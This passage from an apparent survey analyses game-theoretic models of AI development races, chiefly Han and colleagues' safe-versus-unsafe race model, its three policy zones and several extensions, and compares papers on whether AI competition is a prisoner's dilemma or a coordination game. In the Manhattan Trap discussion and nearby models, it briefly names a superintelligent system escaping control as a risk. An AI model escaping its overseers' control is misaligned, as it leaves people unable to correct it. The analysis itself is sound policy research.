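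Making a precaution more effective does not necessarily help it get started. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, model a shield, such as a disease surveillance network, that protects everyone in a group but works only if a quorum of members, the protectors, help run it. Protectors bear an extra cost, and a member gains from becoming one only if this completes the quorum. If the quorum is two or more, the first protector in a population of free riders therefore gains nothing, however effective the shield would be. A more effective shield can still make a mixture of protectors and free riders stable, but only a population that already has enough protectors will reach it.

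*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) adds adaptive players, who respond to circumstances and give up some of their payoff for observation, to a game in which the risk is uncertain. Adding them makes groups succeed more often if their tolerance threshold is low, but less often if it is high.

In all these climate models, a group's failure threatens contributors and free riders alike. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with a technology race, where the danger falls more on individual developers and users, and the winner gains a large advantage over everyone else.

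## The technology race model and its three zones

A developer in a technology race can finish sooner by skimping on safety, but this risks a disaster. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this trade-off to find out when a race needs regulation. They were thinking of companies or countries competing for supremacy in some area of AI, but the model is not specific to AI. The 2020 journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that people who believe a race is under way can start one by acting on that belief.

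### The rules

Two teams develop the same technology, which takes W steps. In every round, each team works either safely or unsafely. A safe team completes one step per round and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe team pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds.

In each round, the teams also split a fixed income b from intermediate products in proportion to their speeds. The first team to complete all W steps wins a prize B, which is much larger than b. Teams that finish together share the prize.

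An unsafe team may suffer a disaster that costs it everything it has gained. The probability is p_r for a team that always works unsafely, and proportionally lower for a team that does so only some of the time. A team that always works safely has no risk of this disaster. The model also includes a simple form of monitoring, in which a team's unsafe work may be detected in each round, and a detected team earns nothing from that round.

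Han and colleagues allow three strategies. AS is always safe, and AU is always unsafe. CS, the conditionally safe strategy, starts safe and then copies what the other team did in the previous round.

If b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and there is no monitoring, a safe team earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Working unsafely is therefore better against either rival, and two unsafe teams also earn more than two safe ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the same numbers and notes that a single round is therefore a game called Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because both players prefer the outcome of their dominant strategies. The race can become a dilemma only when the risk of disaster is included.

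### Payoffs in a short race

Han and colleagues measure success by a team's average payoff per round. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds with half the prize each, which is B/(2W) a round. An unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, or sB/W a round, and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. Without monitoring, the full table for AS and AU is:

| | Meets AS | Meets AU |
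|---|---|---|
| **AS** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + b/2] |

A race is short here if B/W is far greater than b, so that the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose W is 100, B is 10,000 and p_r is 0.6, with the other numbers as before. Against AS and AU respectively, AS gets 51 and 0.6, and AU gets 61 and 30.8. Leaving out b and c changes these payoffs only slightly, to 50 and 0 for AS and 60 and 30 for AU.

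Dividing by B/W, which is 100 in this example, leaves a table with one unknown:

| | Meets AS | Meets AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **AU** | m | m/2 |

Here m is the risk-adjusted speed, s × (1 − p_r), which is an unsafe team's speed s multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − p_r. In the example, m = 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The model gives a safe team zero when it meets an unsafe one, and this has a large effect on the results. The safe team loses the whole prize even if its rival then suffers a disaster. A careful firm might well take over a ruined competitor's market, but the model does not allow for this.

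The payoff to two unsafe teams depends on whether payoffs are averaged over rounds. They share the same prize as two safe teams but reach it sooner, which raises their average payoff per round, as if they could start another race straight away. If teams compared winnings per race instead, two unsafe teams would expect (1 − p_r)/2 each and two safe teams 1/2, so any risk of disaster would make safety the better outcome. *Falling Behind* compares total payoffs, including the income from each round. In its version, safety is better for both teams once the disaster probability for a team that is always unsafe exceeds about 13 per cent. With averages per round, the threshold at the same speed is 33 per cent.

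### The two boundaries

Safety is the preferred collective outcome if two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones:

1/2 > m/2, so m < 1

Since m is s × (1 − p_r), this means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Safety is risk-dominant if its row has the larger total:

1/2 + 0 > m + m/2, so m < 1/3

or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an unsafe team wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, for a total of three halves. A safe team wins only one half, when its rival is also safe.

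These boundaries divide the possible combinations of speed and risk into three zones. Han and colleagues call the area above both boundaries the compliance zone, where safety is the better outcome and imitation selects it. The dilemma zone lies between the boundaries, where safety is still better for the teams but imitation selects unsafe development. The innovation zone lies below both, where imitation selects unsafe development, which also gives the teams a higher average payoff.

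At a speed of 1.5, the dilemma zone covers disaster probabilities from 0.33 to 0.78. At a speed of 3, it covers those from 0.67 to 0.89. Higher speeds therefore shrink both the dilemma zone and the compliance zone, and enlarge the innovation zone. When skipping precautions saves hardly any time, the dilemma zone extends from almost zero to two thirds, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

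Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should enforce safety in a short race only if it falls in the dilemma zone. In the innovation zone, enforcement would lower the teams' payoffs overall. In the compliance zone, they expect it to have no effect, because teams already choose safety. The conclusion about the innovation zone depends on counting only the teams' payoffs and leaving out harm to other people. At a speed of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.3, a race between two unsafe teams falls in the innovation zone even though each has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

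### What happens in a simulated population

To test the boundaries, Han and colleagues calculated the long-run behaviour of 100 teams that copy each other under the Fermi rule and very rarely try a strategy at random. They used β = 0.1, s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1, with a 50 per cent chance in each round that unsafe work would be detected. AU dominated when the disaster probability was 0.6, while AS and CS dominated when it was 0.9.

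With these parameters, the fixation formulas predict that the population spends more than 99.9 per cent of its time in AU when the disaster probability is 0.6. At 0.9, it spends almost no time in AU and about half in each of AS and CS. At 0.6, the all-unsafe population earns about 31 per team per round, compared with 51 if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues found the same pattern at β = 0.01 and β = 0.001, although weaker selection blurs the boundaries.

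In a short race, CS does no better against AU than AS does, because the first round decides who wins the prize. A CS team completes one step in that round while its unsafe rival completes 1.5. It then switches to unsafe work and matches the rival's speed, but it stays half a step behind until the end and wins none of the prize. Against AS or another CS team, it works safely throughout and gets half. Its payoffs in units of B/W are therefore the same as those of AS, and so are its boundaries. Retaliation has more effect in Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a defector loses something in every later round, and there it is enough to turn the game into a stag hunt.

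The payoff formulas slightly overstate how well CS does against an unsafe rival. A CS team that meets such a rival works unsafely in every round after the first, but the formulas leave out its risk of disaster. In a short race, this affects only the CS team's small income per round. Retaliation has more effect in long races, where that income matters more than the prize.

### Two games in the dilemma zone

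Han and colleagues define three zones, but under their payoffs the dilemma zone contains two different games, which require different remedies.

If its rival is unsafe, a team earns m/2 by being unsafe too and nothing by being safe, so being unsafe is the best reply whenever there is any chance of escaping disaster. If the rival is safe, the team earns 1/2 by being safe and m by being unsafe, so it does better by being safe only when m is below 1/2.

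When m is between 1/2 and 1, unsafe work is better against either rival, although both teams would prefer that both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When m is between 1/3 and 1/2, safety is the best reply to safety, so the race is a coordination game, but unsafe work has the larger row total and imitation selects it. The switch from one game to the other comes at

p_r = 1 − 1/(2s)

or 0.67 at a speed of 1.5. Below that probability, a team can profit by cheating on a safe rival. At 0.6, for example, m is 0.6 and cheating pays 0.6 instead of 0.5. At 0.7, m is 0.45 and cheating on a safe rival loses 0.05.

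The prisoner's dilemma takes up three quarters of the dilemma zone at every speed, because it covers values of m from 1/2 to 1, while the rest of the zone covers only 1/3 to 1/2, a range one third as wide.

For the coordination games, the tipping share of safe teams is

x* = (m/2) / [(1/2 − m) + m/2] = m / (1 − m)

This equals one half when m is 1/3, at the boundary of the compliance zone. If selection is weak and the population large, the one-third law adds another line at m = 1/4, where the tipping share is one third. At a speed of 1.5, all four lines give:

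| Disaster probability | Risk-adjusted speed m | Kind of game | Zone | Under imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Above 1 | Deadlock | Innovation | Unsafe work prevails |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 1/2 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma | Unsafe work prevails |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Coordination game | Dilemma | Unsafe work prevails |
| 0.78 to 0.83 | 1/4 to 1/3 | Coordination game | Compliance | Safety prevails, but a lone safe team does worse than under random copying |
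| Above 0.83 | Below 1/4 | Coordination game | Compliance | Safety prevails, and a lone safe team does better than under random copying |

### Unsafe habits in the compliance zone

In the compliance zone, teams choose safety of their own accord in the long run, but unsafe work remains an equilibrium throughout the zone because a lone safe team loses every race against an unsafe rival. The two airlines could escape this trap if the scanner was cheap enough, since screening was then the better choice whatever the partner did. In the race, safety is never the best reply to an unsafe rival unless disaster is certain.

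How hard it is to leave the unsafe equilibrium depends on the tipping share. At a speed of 1.5, these are:

| Disaster probability | Tipping share of safe teams |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8% |

At a disaster probability of 0.8, a population with fewer than 43 per cent safe teams moves towards unsafe work, even though four out of five unsafe teams lose everything. The unsafe teams that avoid disaster win so much against safe rivals that unsafe teams still do better on average.

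Chance can carry a finite population past the tipping share, but it may take far too long. With the parameters from Han and colleagues' simulation and a disaster probability of 0.8, a single safe team in an unsafe population has about one chance in 13 trillion of being copied by everyone. An unsafe newcomer in a safe population has an even smaller chance, which is why the population is safe almost all of the time in the long-run calculation. At a disaster probability of 0.9, the safe team's chance is about one in 1,060. That is still well below the one in 100 under random copying, because selection in this simulation is too strong for the one-third law to apply.

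Weaker selection shortens the wait for a safe team to take over, but it also favours safety less strongly. At β = 0.001 and a disaster probability of 0.8, a lone safe team takes over the population 0.9 per cent of the time, but a population of AS and AU teams would be safe only 58 per cent of the time.

The claim that enforcement has no effect in the compliance zone is true only of an industry that is already safe. An industry that starts out unsafe could, for practical purposes, stay that way indefinitely, and a temporary rule that got enough teams to adopt safety would help a great deal. Han and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that incentives might speed up the adoption of safety in this zone, particularly if teams are still experimenting.

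### What assurance can achieve

The distinction between the two games matters for policy because a team in a coordination game wants to be safe if its rivals are. At a disaster probability of 0.7, a team more than 82 per cent sure of a safe rival does best to be safe itself, so inspections that made every team that confident would be enough without fines. At a probability of 0.6, perfect inspections alone would achieve nothing, because a team certain of a safe rival would still gain by cheating. A regulator would have to take away at least 0.1 of the 0.6 that cheating earns.

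A team's public promise to be safe may not reassure its rivals. An unsafe team earns m against a safe rival and only m/2 against an unsafe one, so it gains by convincing others to be safe. Aumann described this situation, in which a player will propose cooperation whatever he intends to do. Teams would need evidence of each other's conduct, which they could get by giving inspectors access.

Retaliation does not provide assurance either, since CS learns that its rival is unsafe only when the race is lost. A commitment that takes effect before the race starts is more useful. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a national race to build artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), suggests that one side could credibly commit to cooperate if the other does. In a coordination game, that should be enough to get the other side to cooperate.

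This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to the evolutionary model, because teams there imitate others and have no beliefs that assurance could change. The closest equivalent in the model is an event that moves many teams to safety at once, so that the rest switch by copying them. This works only if the event pushes the share of safe teams past the tipping point, and a prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point.

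### Which game describes competition in AI?

People who describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma think a developer would want to press ahead even if all its rivals had stopped or slowed to a safe pace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country could break out of it too easily and a few months' lead could be permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that takes the opposite view, quotes him along with Hunter Ash, who compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can hold nuclear weapons in reserve to deter an attack, but if building superintelligence is the same act as using it, Ash argues, a country that has kept to an agreement has nothing to retaliate with when the other side cheats. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster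 is "well north of 50%".

The essay's reply is a small model of two sides that each build or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster that ruins both. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and the winner's system may again cause a disaster. Losing to the other side is as bad as winning is good. Pausing is then the best reply to a pause if

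chance of disaster × harm of disaster > chance of success × gain from winning

The chance of disaster has to be above 10 per cent when the harm is nine times the gain, and above 1 per cent when the harm is 99 times the gain. The threshold rises to 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure, only if the harm is no greater than the gain.

The race model of Han and colleagues comes close to that last assumption. Two safe teams get half the prize each. If we ignore the gain in speed, an unsafe team gets half a prize more than that if it beats a safe team and half a prize less if it suffers a disaster. Because the gain and the loss are equal, the unsafe choice is better unless disaster is more likely than not. A speed of 1.5 increases the gain from winning and raises the threshold from 50 to 67 per cent. Much of the disagreement about the kind of game is therefore about how much worse a disaster would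 be than an ordinary defeat.

The essay shows that an agreement can be an equilibrium but doesn't address whether it is risk-dominant. In its model, pausing has the larger row total only if the expected harm of disaster is more than twice the expected gain from winning. If the harm is nine times the gain, the chance of disaster must be above 18 per cent. Between 10 and 18 per cent, the two sides would keep an agreement they trusted, but a side that thought the other equally likely to pause or build would build.

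The nine-to-one ratio is also open to question. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might consider the gain from winning much closer in size to the harm from disaster, and would then face a prisoner's dilemma at levels of risk that other people find intolerable.

*The Manhattan Trap* reaches the coordination game through a different argument. A race for superintelligence makes sense only if the winner gets a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and would let whoever ran it dominate their own country. These dangers grow with the advantage that motivates the race. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, two cooperators get 10 each and two defectors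 get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the cooperator with 0. With these numbers, cooperation is risk-dominant and its tipping share is only one ninth.

But the paper also gives an example in which a country races. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States holds back. It regards either outcome as the worst possible, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10 per cent. A country in a coordination game can therefore still need very reliable verification before it holds back.

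Other models produce both games, depending on the stakes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop the technology. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, both are likely to speed up. If the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable, so the title describes only part of the model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cooperation could become possible when a race model includes cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control.

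Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They allow one state to be ahead of the other and find four kinds of situation:

| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, and this is the only stable outcome |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
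| Subversion | The leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it |
| Safe harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does |

The preemption cases include the prisoner's dilemma and are most common when the states are almost level. If losing control would be harmful enough, pausing becomes the best choice, even against a state that races. This can't happen in the short race of Han and colleagues, where a safe team that meets an unsafe one has nothing left to lose. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe ruins both states, so a state that joins a race adds to a danger it already faces. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters and polls, but they accept that there is limited room for a moratorium at present.

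Companies may face different incentives from states. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) refer to the September 2026 calls by the heads of leading AI companies to slow development. They study two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can change its speed at any time and sees how far the other has got. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

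When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint is not if the firms start level. At intermediate risks, both racing and pacing (staying close to what safety research can support) are equilibria, as in a coordination game. At high risks, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but however fast it gets, racing is an equilibrium too at some levels of risk. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that stops pacing can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

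Restraint is possible in this model, even though the firms ignore harm to others, because they can respond to each other before the race is over and a disaster would cost them profits they are already earning. In Han and colleagues' short race, by contrast, the outcome is settled after the first round, and income from existing products is negligible. An AI company with a large existing business that can observe its rivals is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. A start-up with little to lose and one chance at a huge prize is closer to an unsafe team in the short race, and may well face a prisoner's dilemma even if its larger competitors do not.

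The same industry can also face different games over different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis likewise used both games to analyse the security dilemma, in which one state's military defences threaten another. The race model links the two decisions because it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A precaution that costs money but takes no time would not make a firm lose the race to a careless rival, so firms might adopt it even when they could not agree to slow the race itself.

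## How the zone boundaries depend on the model's assumptions

With two teams, a short race and a speed of 1.5, the teams are better off with safety when the probability of disaster is above 0.33, and imitation selects safety when it is above 0.78. These thresholds are the preferred line and the selection line. Their positions depend on how many teams compete, how long the race lasts, what an early finish is worth and whom a disaster hurts. Some of these assumptions have little effect, but others can remove a whole zone.

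### More rivals

Han and colleagues also analysed races among N teams, which split the prize equally if they finish together. In units of B/W, each team gets 1/N if all are safe and m/N if all are unsafe, where m is the risk-adjusted speed. Safety is therefore the preferred outcome when m is below 1, as with two teams, so the preferred line stays at 1 − 1/s.

The selection line rises. The group version of the sum inequality adds up a team's payoffs over every possible number of safe rivals, from 0 to N − 1. A safe team wins part of the prize only if all its rivals are safe, so its payoffs add up to 1/N. An unsafe team always wins part of it: m if no other team is unsafe, m/2 if one other is, and so on down to m/N. Its total is m × H_N, where

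H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

Safety has the larger total when 1/N exceeds m × H_N, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

For two teams, N × H_N is 2 × 1.5, which is the 3 in the original formula. At a speed of 1.5 the lines are:

| Teams | Safety preferred above | Cheating on safe rivals stops paying above | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
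| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Cheating also becomes more tempting because, with N teams, a team that follows the rules can expect only 1/N of the prize, while a lone cheat still takes all of it. They write that the compliance zone disappears as the number of teams grows. With five teams, it exists only when the probability of disaster is above 0.94.

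Unsafe habits also become harder to escape as the number of teams, N, grows. If a share x of the population is safe, a safe team's expected payoff is x^(N − 1)/N, and an unsafe team's is m(1 + x + … + x^(N − 1))/N. At a disaster probability of 0.95, which is in the compliance zone for both two and five teams, the tipping share, where these payoffs are equal, is 8 per cent with two teams and 66 per cent with five.

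*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that rivals make racing worse. In this model, a catastrophe at any AI company destroys what all of them stand to gain, and each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. Each considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and that share shrinks as companies are added. If the industry's total danger at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of companies, each company races harder when there are more of them. If each company instead adds a fixed danger of its own, companies may individually slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

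### Long races

When a race takes long enough, income along the way matters more than the prize. In a race of a million steps for a prize of 10,000, two safe teams gain only 0.005 a round from the prize and 1 a round from their products. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the payoffs per round are then approximately:

| | Meets AS | Meets AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **AU** | 2.4 × (1 − p_r) | 2 × (1 − p_r) |

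Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones when p_r is above 0.5. In general, this boundary is at 2c/b, so it depends on the cost of safety relative to the income from products. It doesn't depend on speed, because two equally fast teams split the same income however fast they are. AS has the larger row total when 1.6 exceeds 4.4 × (1 − p_r), which happens when p_r is above 0.64.

The conditionally safe strategy, CS, does much better here than in a short race because losing the first round to AU barely reduces its average payoff. In Han and colleagues' payoff table, CS earns about 2 a round against AU and 1 against another CS team. AU earns 2 × (1 − p_r) against either, where p_r is the probability of disaster. CS therefore has the larger row total when 3 exceeds 4 × (1 − p_r), which happens when p_r exceeds 0.25.

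This reverses the dilemma. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation favours CS over AU, and a population of CS teams works safely, although the teams would earn more on average if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should promote risk-taking in such cases to raise social welfare, by which they mean the teams' average payoff.

More rivals would widen the range in which this advice applies. The income b is fixed, so N safe teams get b/N each, but each still pays the full cost c. Without detection, the line for the preferred outcome is at N × c/b, or 0.75 for three teams. With four teams, each team's cost equals its share of the income, so safety is never the preferred outcome. The line for CS stays at c/b, or 0.25, for any number of teams.

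### Does a conditionally safe team run a risk?

The payoff table includes no disaster risk for a CS team that turns unsafe against AU, and the advice to promote risk-taking depends partly on this omission. The omission hardly matters in a short race, but in a long one the team's disaster probability should be close to p_r. Without that risk, a CS team earns twice as much against an unsafe rival as against another CS team, and much of its success comes from unsafe work that never leads to disaster.

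A later version of the game suggests a possible reason. The instructions for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* included the rule that "only the race winner(s) may suffer a personal setback". Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, explain that a company that finishes behind therefore keeps its income from each round, however unsafe it has been. A CS team always finishes half a step behind an AU rival, so under this rule it would escape the setback.

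Exempting the loser from disaster is reasonable if the danger comes from being first to release a powerful system. It is hard to defend in a long race, where the prize that separates winner from loser is worth almost nothing per round. Two teams may have done the same unsafe work for all but one of hundreds of thousands of rounds, yet only the team half a step ahead can suffer a disaster. If disasters come from the unsafe work itself, such as selling untested products, both teams should face the risk.

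Charging CS the full risk changes its payoff against AU from 2 to 2 × (1 − p_r). The condition for CS to be selected over AU becomes

1 + 2 × (1 − p_r) > 4 × (1 − p_r)

which simplifies to 1 > 2 × (1 − p_r), the test for the preferred outcome. The line for CS moves from 0.25 to 0.5, and the range in which imitation favours CS against the teams' interests is gone. The two lines coincide for any costs and any number of teams. CS and AU now earn the same when they meet, so those payoffs cancel out of the sum inequality, as they do in the coordination games where mistakes lead a population to the better equilibrium.

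Without detection, the case for promoting risk-taking in a long race depends on the exemption. Comparing AS with AU does not support that case either, because imitation favours AS over AU only once the disaster probability reaches 0.64, well above the preferred line.

### Detection

Han and colleagues' advice holds up better when somebody is watching. In a short race, detection hardly matters, because it costs an unsafe team only a round's income and not the prize. In a long race it changes the lines as follows, with the other numbers as before:

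| Chance of detection per round | Safety preferred above | AS selected over AU above | CS selected over AU above, with no disaster risk for CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Any risk | 0.17 |

(If CS bears the full risk, its line is again the same as the preferred line.)

The line for AS falls fastest because all the income a detected team loses goes to its rival. An unsafe team therefore loses money to a safe competitor whenever inspectors catch it, and never gets any back. When two unsafe teams meet, each gains from the other's detection, and they lose income as a pair only if inspectors catch both in the same round, which happens in about 6 per cent of rounds at a detection rate of 0.25. Detection thus gives safe teams a large advantage over unsafe ones but only slightly reduces the income of a wholly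 unsafe population.

Once the detection rate exceeds about 18 per cent, the line for AS is below the preferred line, and imitation can select safety where the teams would earn more by being unsafe. At a detection rate of 50 per cent and a disaster probability of 20 per cent, two unsafe teams each earn 1.2 a round and two safe teams each earn 1, yet imitation favours AS. Han and colleagues suggest less monitoring in such cases. They also considered a heavier penalty, in which a detected team loses its income for a large part of the remaining race. In a long race, this has the same effect as certain detection in every round.

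The advice follows from the arithmetic, but it is an odd guide for a regulator. The average payoff that less monitoring would raise counts only the developers, while inspectors exist mainly to protect other people.

### What an early finish is worth

The innovation zone exists in the short race only because Han and colleagues average payoffs over rounds, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also averages payoffs over rounds.

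If teams compare their winnings per race instead, any risk of disaster makes safety the preferred outcome, and the selection line moves too. An unsafe team expects 1 − p_r of the prize against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one, so safety has the larger row total when

1/2 > (3/2) × (1 − p_r)

or p_r is above 2/3. The lines are now at 0 and 0.67 whatever the speed, and there is no innovation zone. Every disaster probability up to two thirds falls in the dilemma zone.

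The game in *Falling Behind* comes close to this. Its prize is a fixed 100 units, and a random draw ends the race regardless of how fast the players have been. Over the expected nine rounds, AS earns 59 against AS and 5.4 against AU, while AU earns 121.6 against AS and 68 against AU, before allowing for disaster. The preferred line is at about 0.13, and the selection line is at 0.66. The preferred line is above zero only because unsafe players earn more in each round.

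The right accounting depends on what a team does after the race. Averages per round suit a firm that can go straight on to another race for a similar prize, as a company with a steady series of products might, but not a race for lasting supremacy, which happens once. Finishing such a race early still has some value, because people prefer to receive a prize sooner, but the effect is small at ordinary discount rates. If a year's head start makes the prize worth 10 per cent more, the lines are at 0.09 and 0.70. Gan assumes that AI companies discount the future by 0.25 per cent a month. At that rate, finishing in 18 months instead of 27 adds about 2 per cent to the value of the prize and puts the lines at 0.02 and 0.67.

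A single race for supremacy has almost no innovation zone, even if one counts only the teams' own payoffs. Han and colleagues' warning that regulation could harm a short race is therefore weakest for this kind of race, which has the highest stakes.

### Sharing the disaster with the rival

In the basic model, a disaster wipes out only the unsafe team's gains. Han and colleagues also let it take a fraction γ of the safe rival's payoff, from 0 to 1. This does not move either zone boundary in the short race. A safe team that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so a disaster can take only its small income from products. In the earlier example, that income is 0.6 a round, compared with 51 for a team that shares the prize with another safe team.

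In a long race, the safe team has more to lose. If the disaster destroys everything for both teams, the line for AS rises from 0.64 to 0.74 and the line for CS from 0.25 to 0.5. The CS line also reaches 0.5 if CS bears the consequences of its own unsafe work. A shared disaster makes unsafe work more common because it hurts the safe team without increasing the unsafe team's loss. Han and colleagues see a benefit in this because the teams' average payoff rises where unsafe work is the preferred outcome.

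The calculation leaves the payoff of two unsafe teams unchanged, as if they shared a single risk. If each team can cause its own independent disaster and either disaster ruins both teams, each escapes with probability (1 − p_r)² instead of 1 − p_r. A shared disaster would then move the lines, because two unsafe teams are more dangerous than one. At a speed of 1.5, the preferred line in the short race would fall from 0.33 to 0.18 and the selection line from 0.78 to 0.71.

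The lines also move if the loser has something left to protect. Suppose each team has an existing business that earns as much per round as the whole prize would. (Han and colleagues do not consider this case.) At a speed of 1.5 with a single risk, the lines are:

| | Safety preferred above | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|---|
| No other business | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Other business, disaster ruins only the unsafe team | 0.14 | 0.41 |
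| Other business, disaster ruins both teams | 0.14 | 0.54 |

A team with a valuable business has much more reason to be careful. But when a rival's disaster would destroy that business anyway, being careful protects less of it, so the selection line is higher in the last row than in the row above.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms in roughly this position. Each earns profits throughout, and more when it is ahead, but a disaster caused by the more advanced firm's technology ends the profits of both. When the risk is low compared with the gains from further development, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by a definite point. But if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes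 becomes an equilibrium, so even firms with a great deal to lose may fail to stop in time.

### Harm to everyone else

None of these payoffs includes losses to people outside the race. *Falling Behind* lists its focus on private risk among its limitations, since many real safety failures harm other firms or society more broadly. Gan's benchmark for a coordinated industry also includes only the companies' stakes and leaves out losses that customers and others might suffer.

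Outsiders are easy to add to the short race, although Han and colleagues do not do so and the following extension is not part of their model. Take the payoff of a safe team among safe teams as one unit. Unsafe teams then earn s × (1 − p_r) each. Let E be the harm that one team's disaster does to outsiders, in the same unit. Counting everybody, safety is better when

1 > s × (1 − p_r) − p_r × E

which gives

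p_r > (s − 1)/(s + E)

With E at zero, this is the original preferred line. At a speed of 1.5 the line falls quickly as the harm grows:

| Harm to outsiders, compared with a safe team's payoff | Safety preferred above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Equal | 0.20 |
| 10 times | 0.04 |
| 100 times | 0.005 |

The selection line does not move, because teams copy whichever strategy earns more, and harm to outsiders does not reduce a team's earnings unless a court or regulator makes the team pay. The dilemma zone therefore expands to cover most of the innovation zone. If a disaster does ten times as much harm as a safe team earns, the dilemma zone runs from a disaster probability of 0.04 to 0.78.

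Outsiders may also gain from new technology. If they receive a benefit u for every unit the teams earn, E in the formula becomes E/(1 + u). When u is 9, a harm of ten units counts as one, and the line returns to 0.20. A regulator judging whether a race is in the innovation zone therefore has to compare the possible harm with the benefits to everyone, rather than rely on the size of the prize alone.

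Counting harm to outsiders also weakens the advice to promote risk-taking in long races. At a detection rate of 0.5, safety is better for the teams only when the probability of disaster is above 0.33. If a disaster harms outsiders by as much as a safe team earns, counting that harm lowers the threshold to 0.20. If the harm is ten times as large, the threshold is about 0.04.

### When the winner does not take everything

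In the short race, the team that finishes first takes the whole prize. Many models of AI competition make a similar assumption, but several works that use or discuss it raise doubts. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, the assumption may be wrong if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage, independent discovery or the spread of the technology prevents anyone from keeping it exclusive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key issue. It adds that worry about such an advantage could lead otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. Exaggerating the likelihood of a decisive advantage would therefore also be dangerous.

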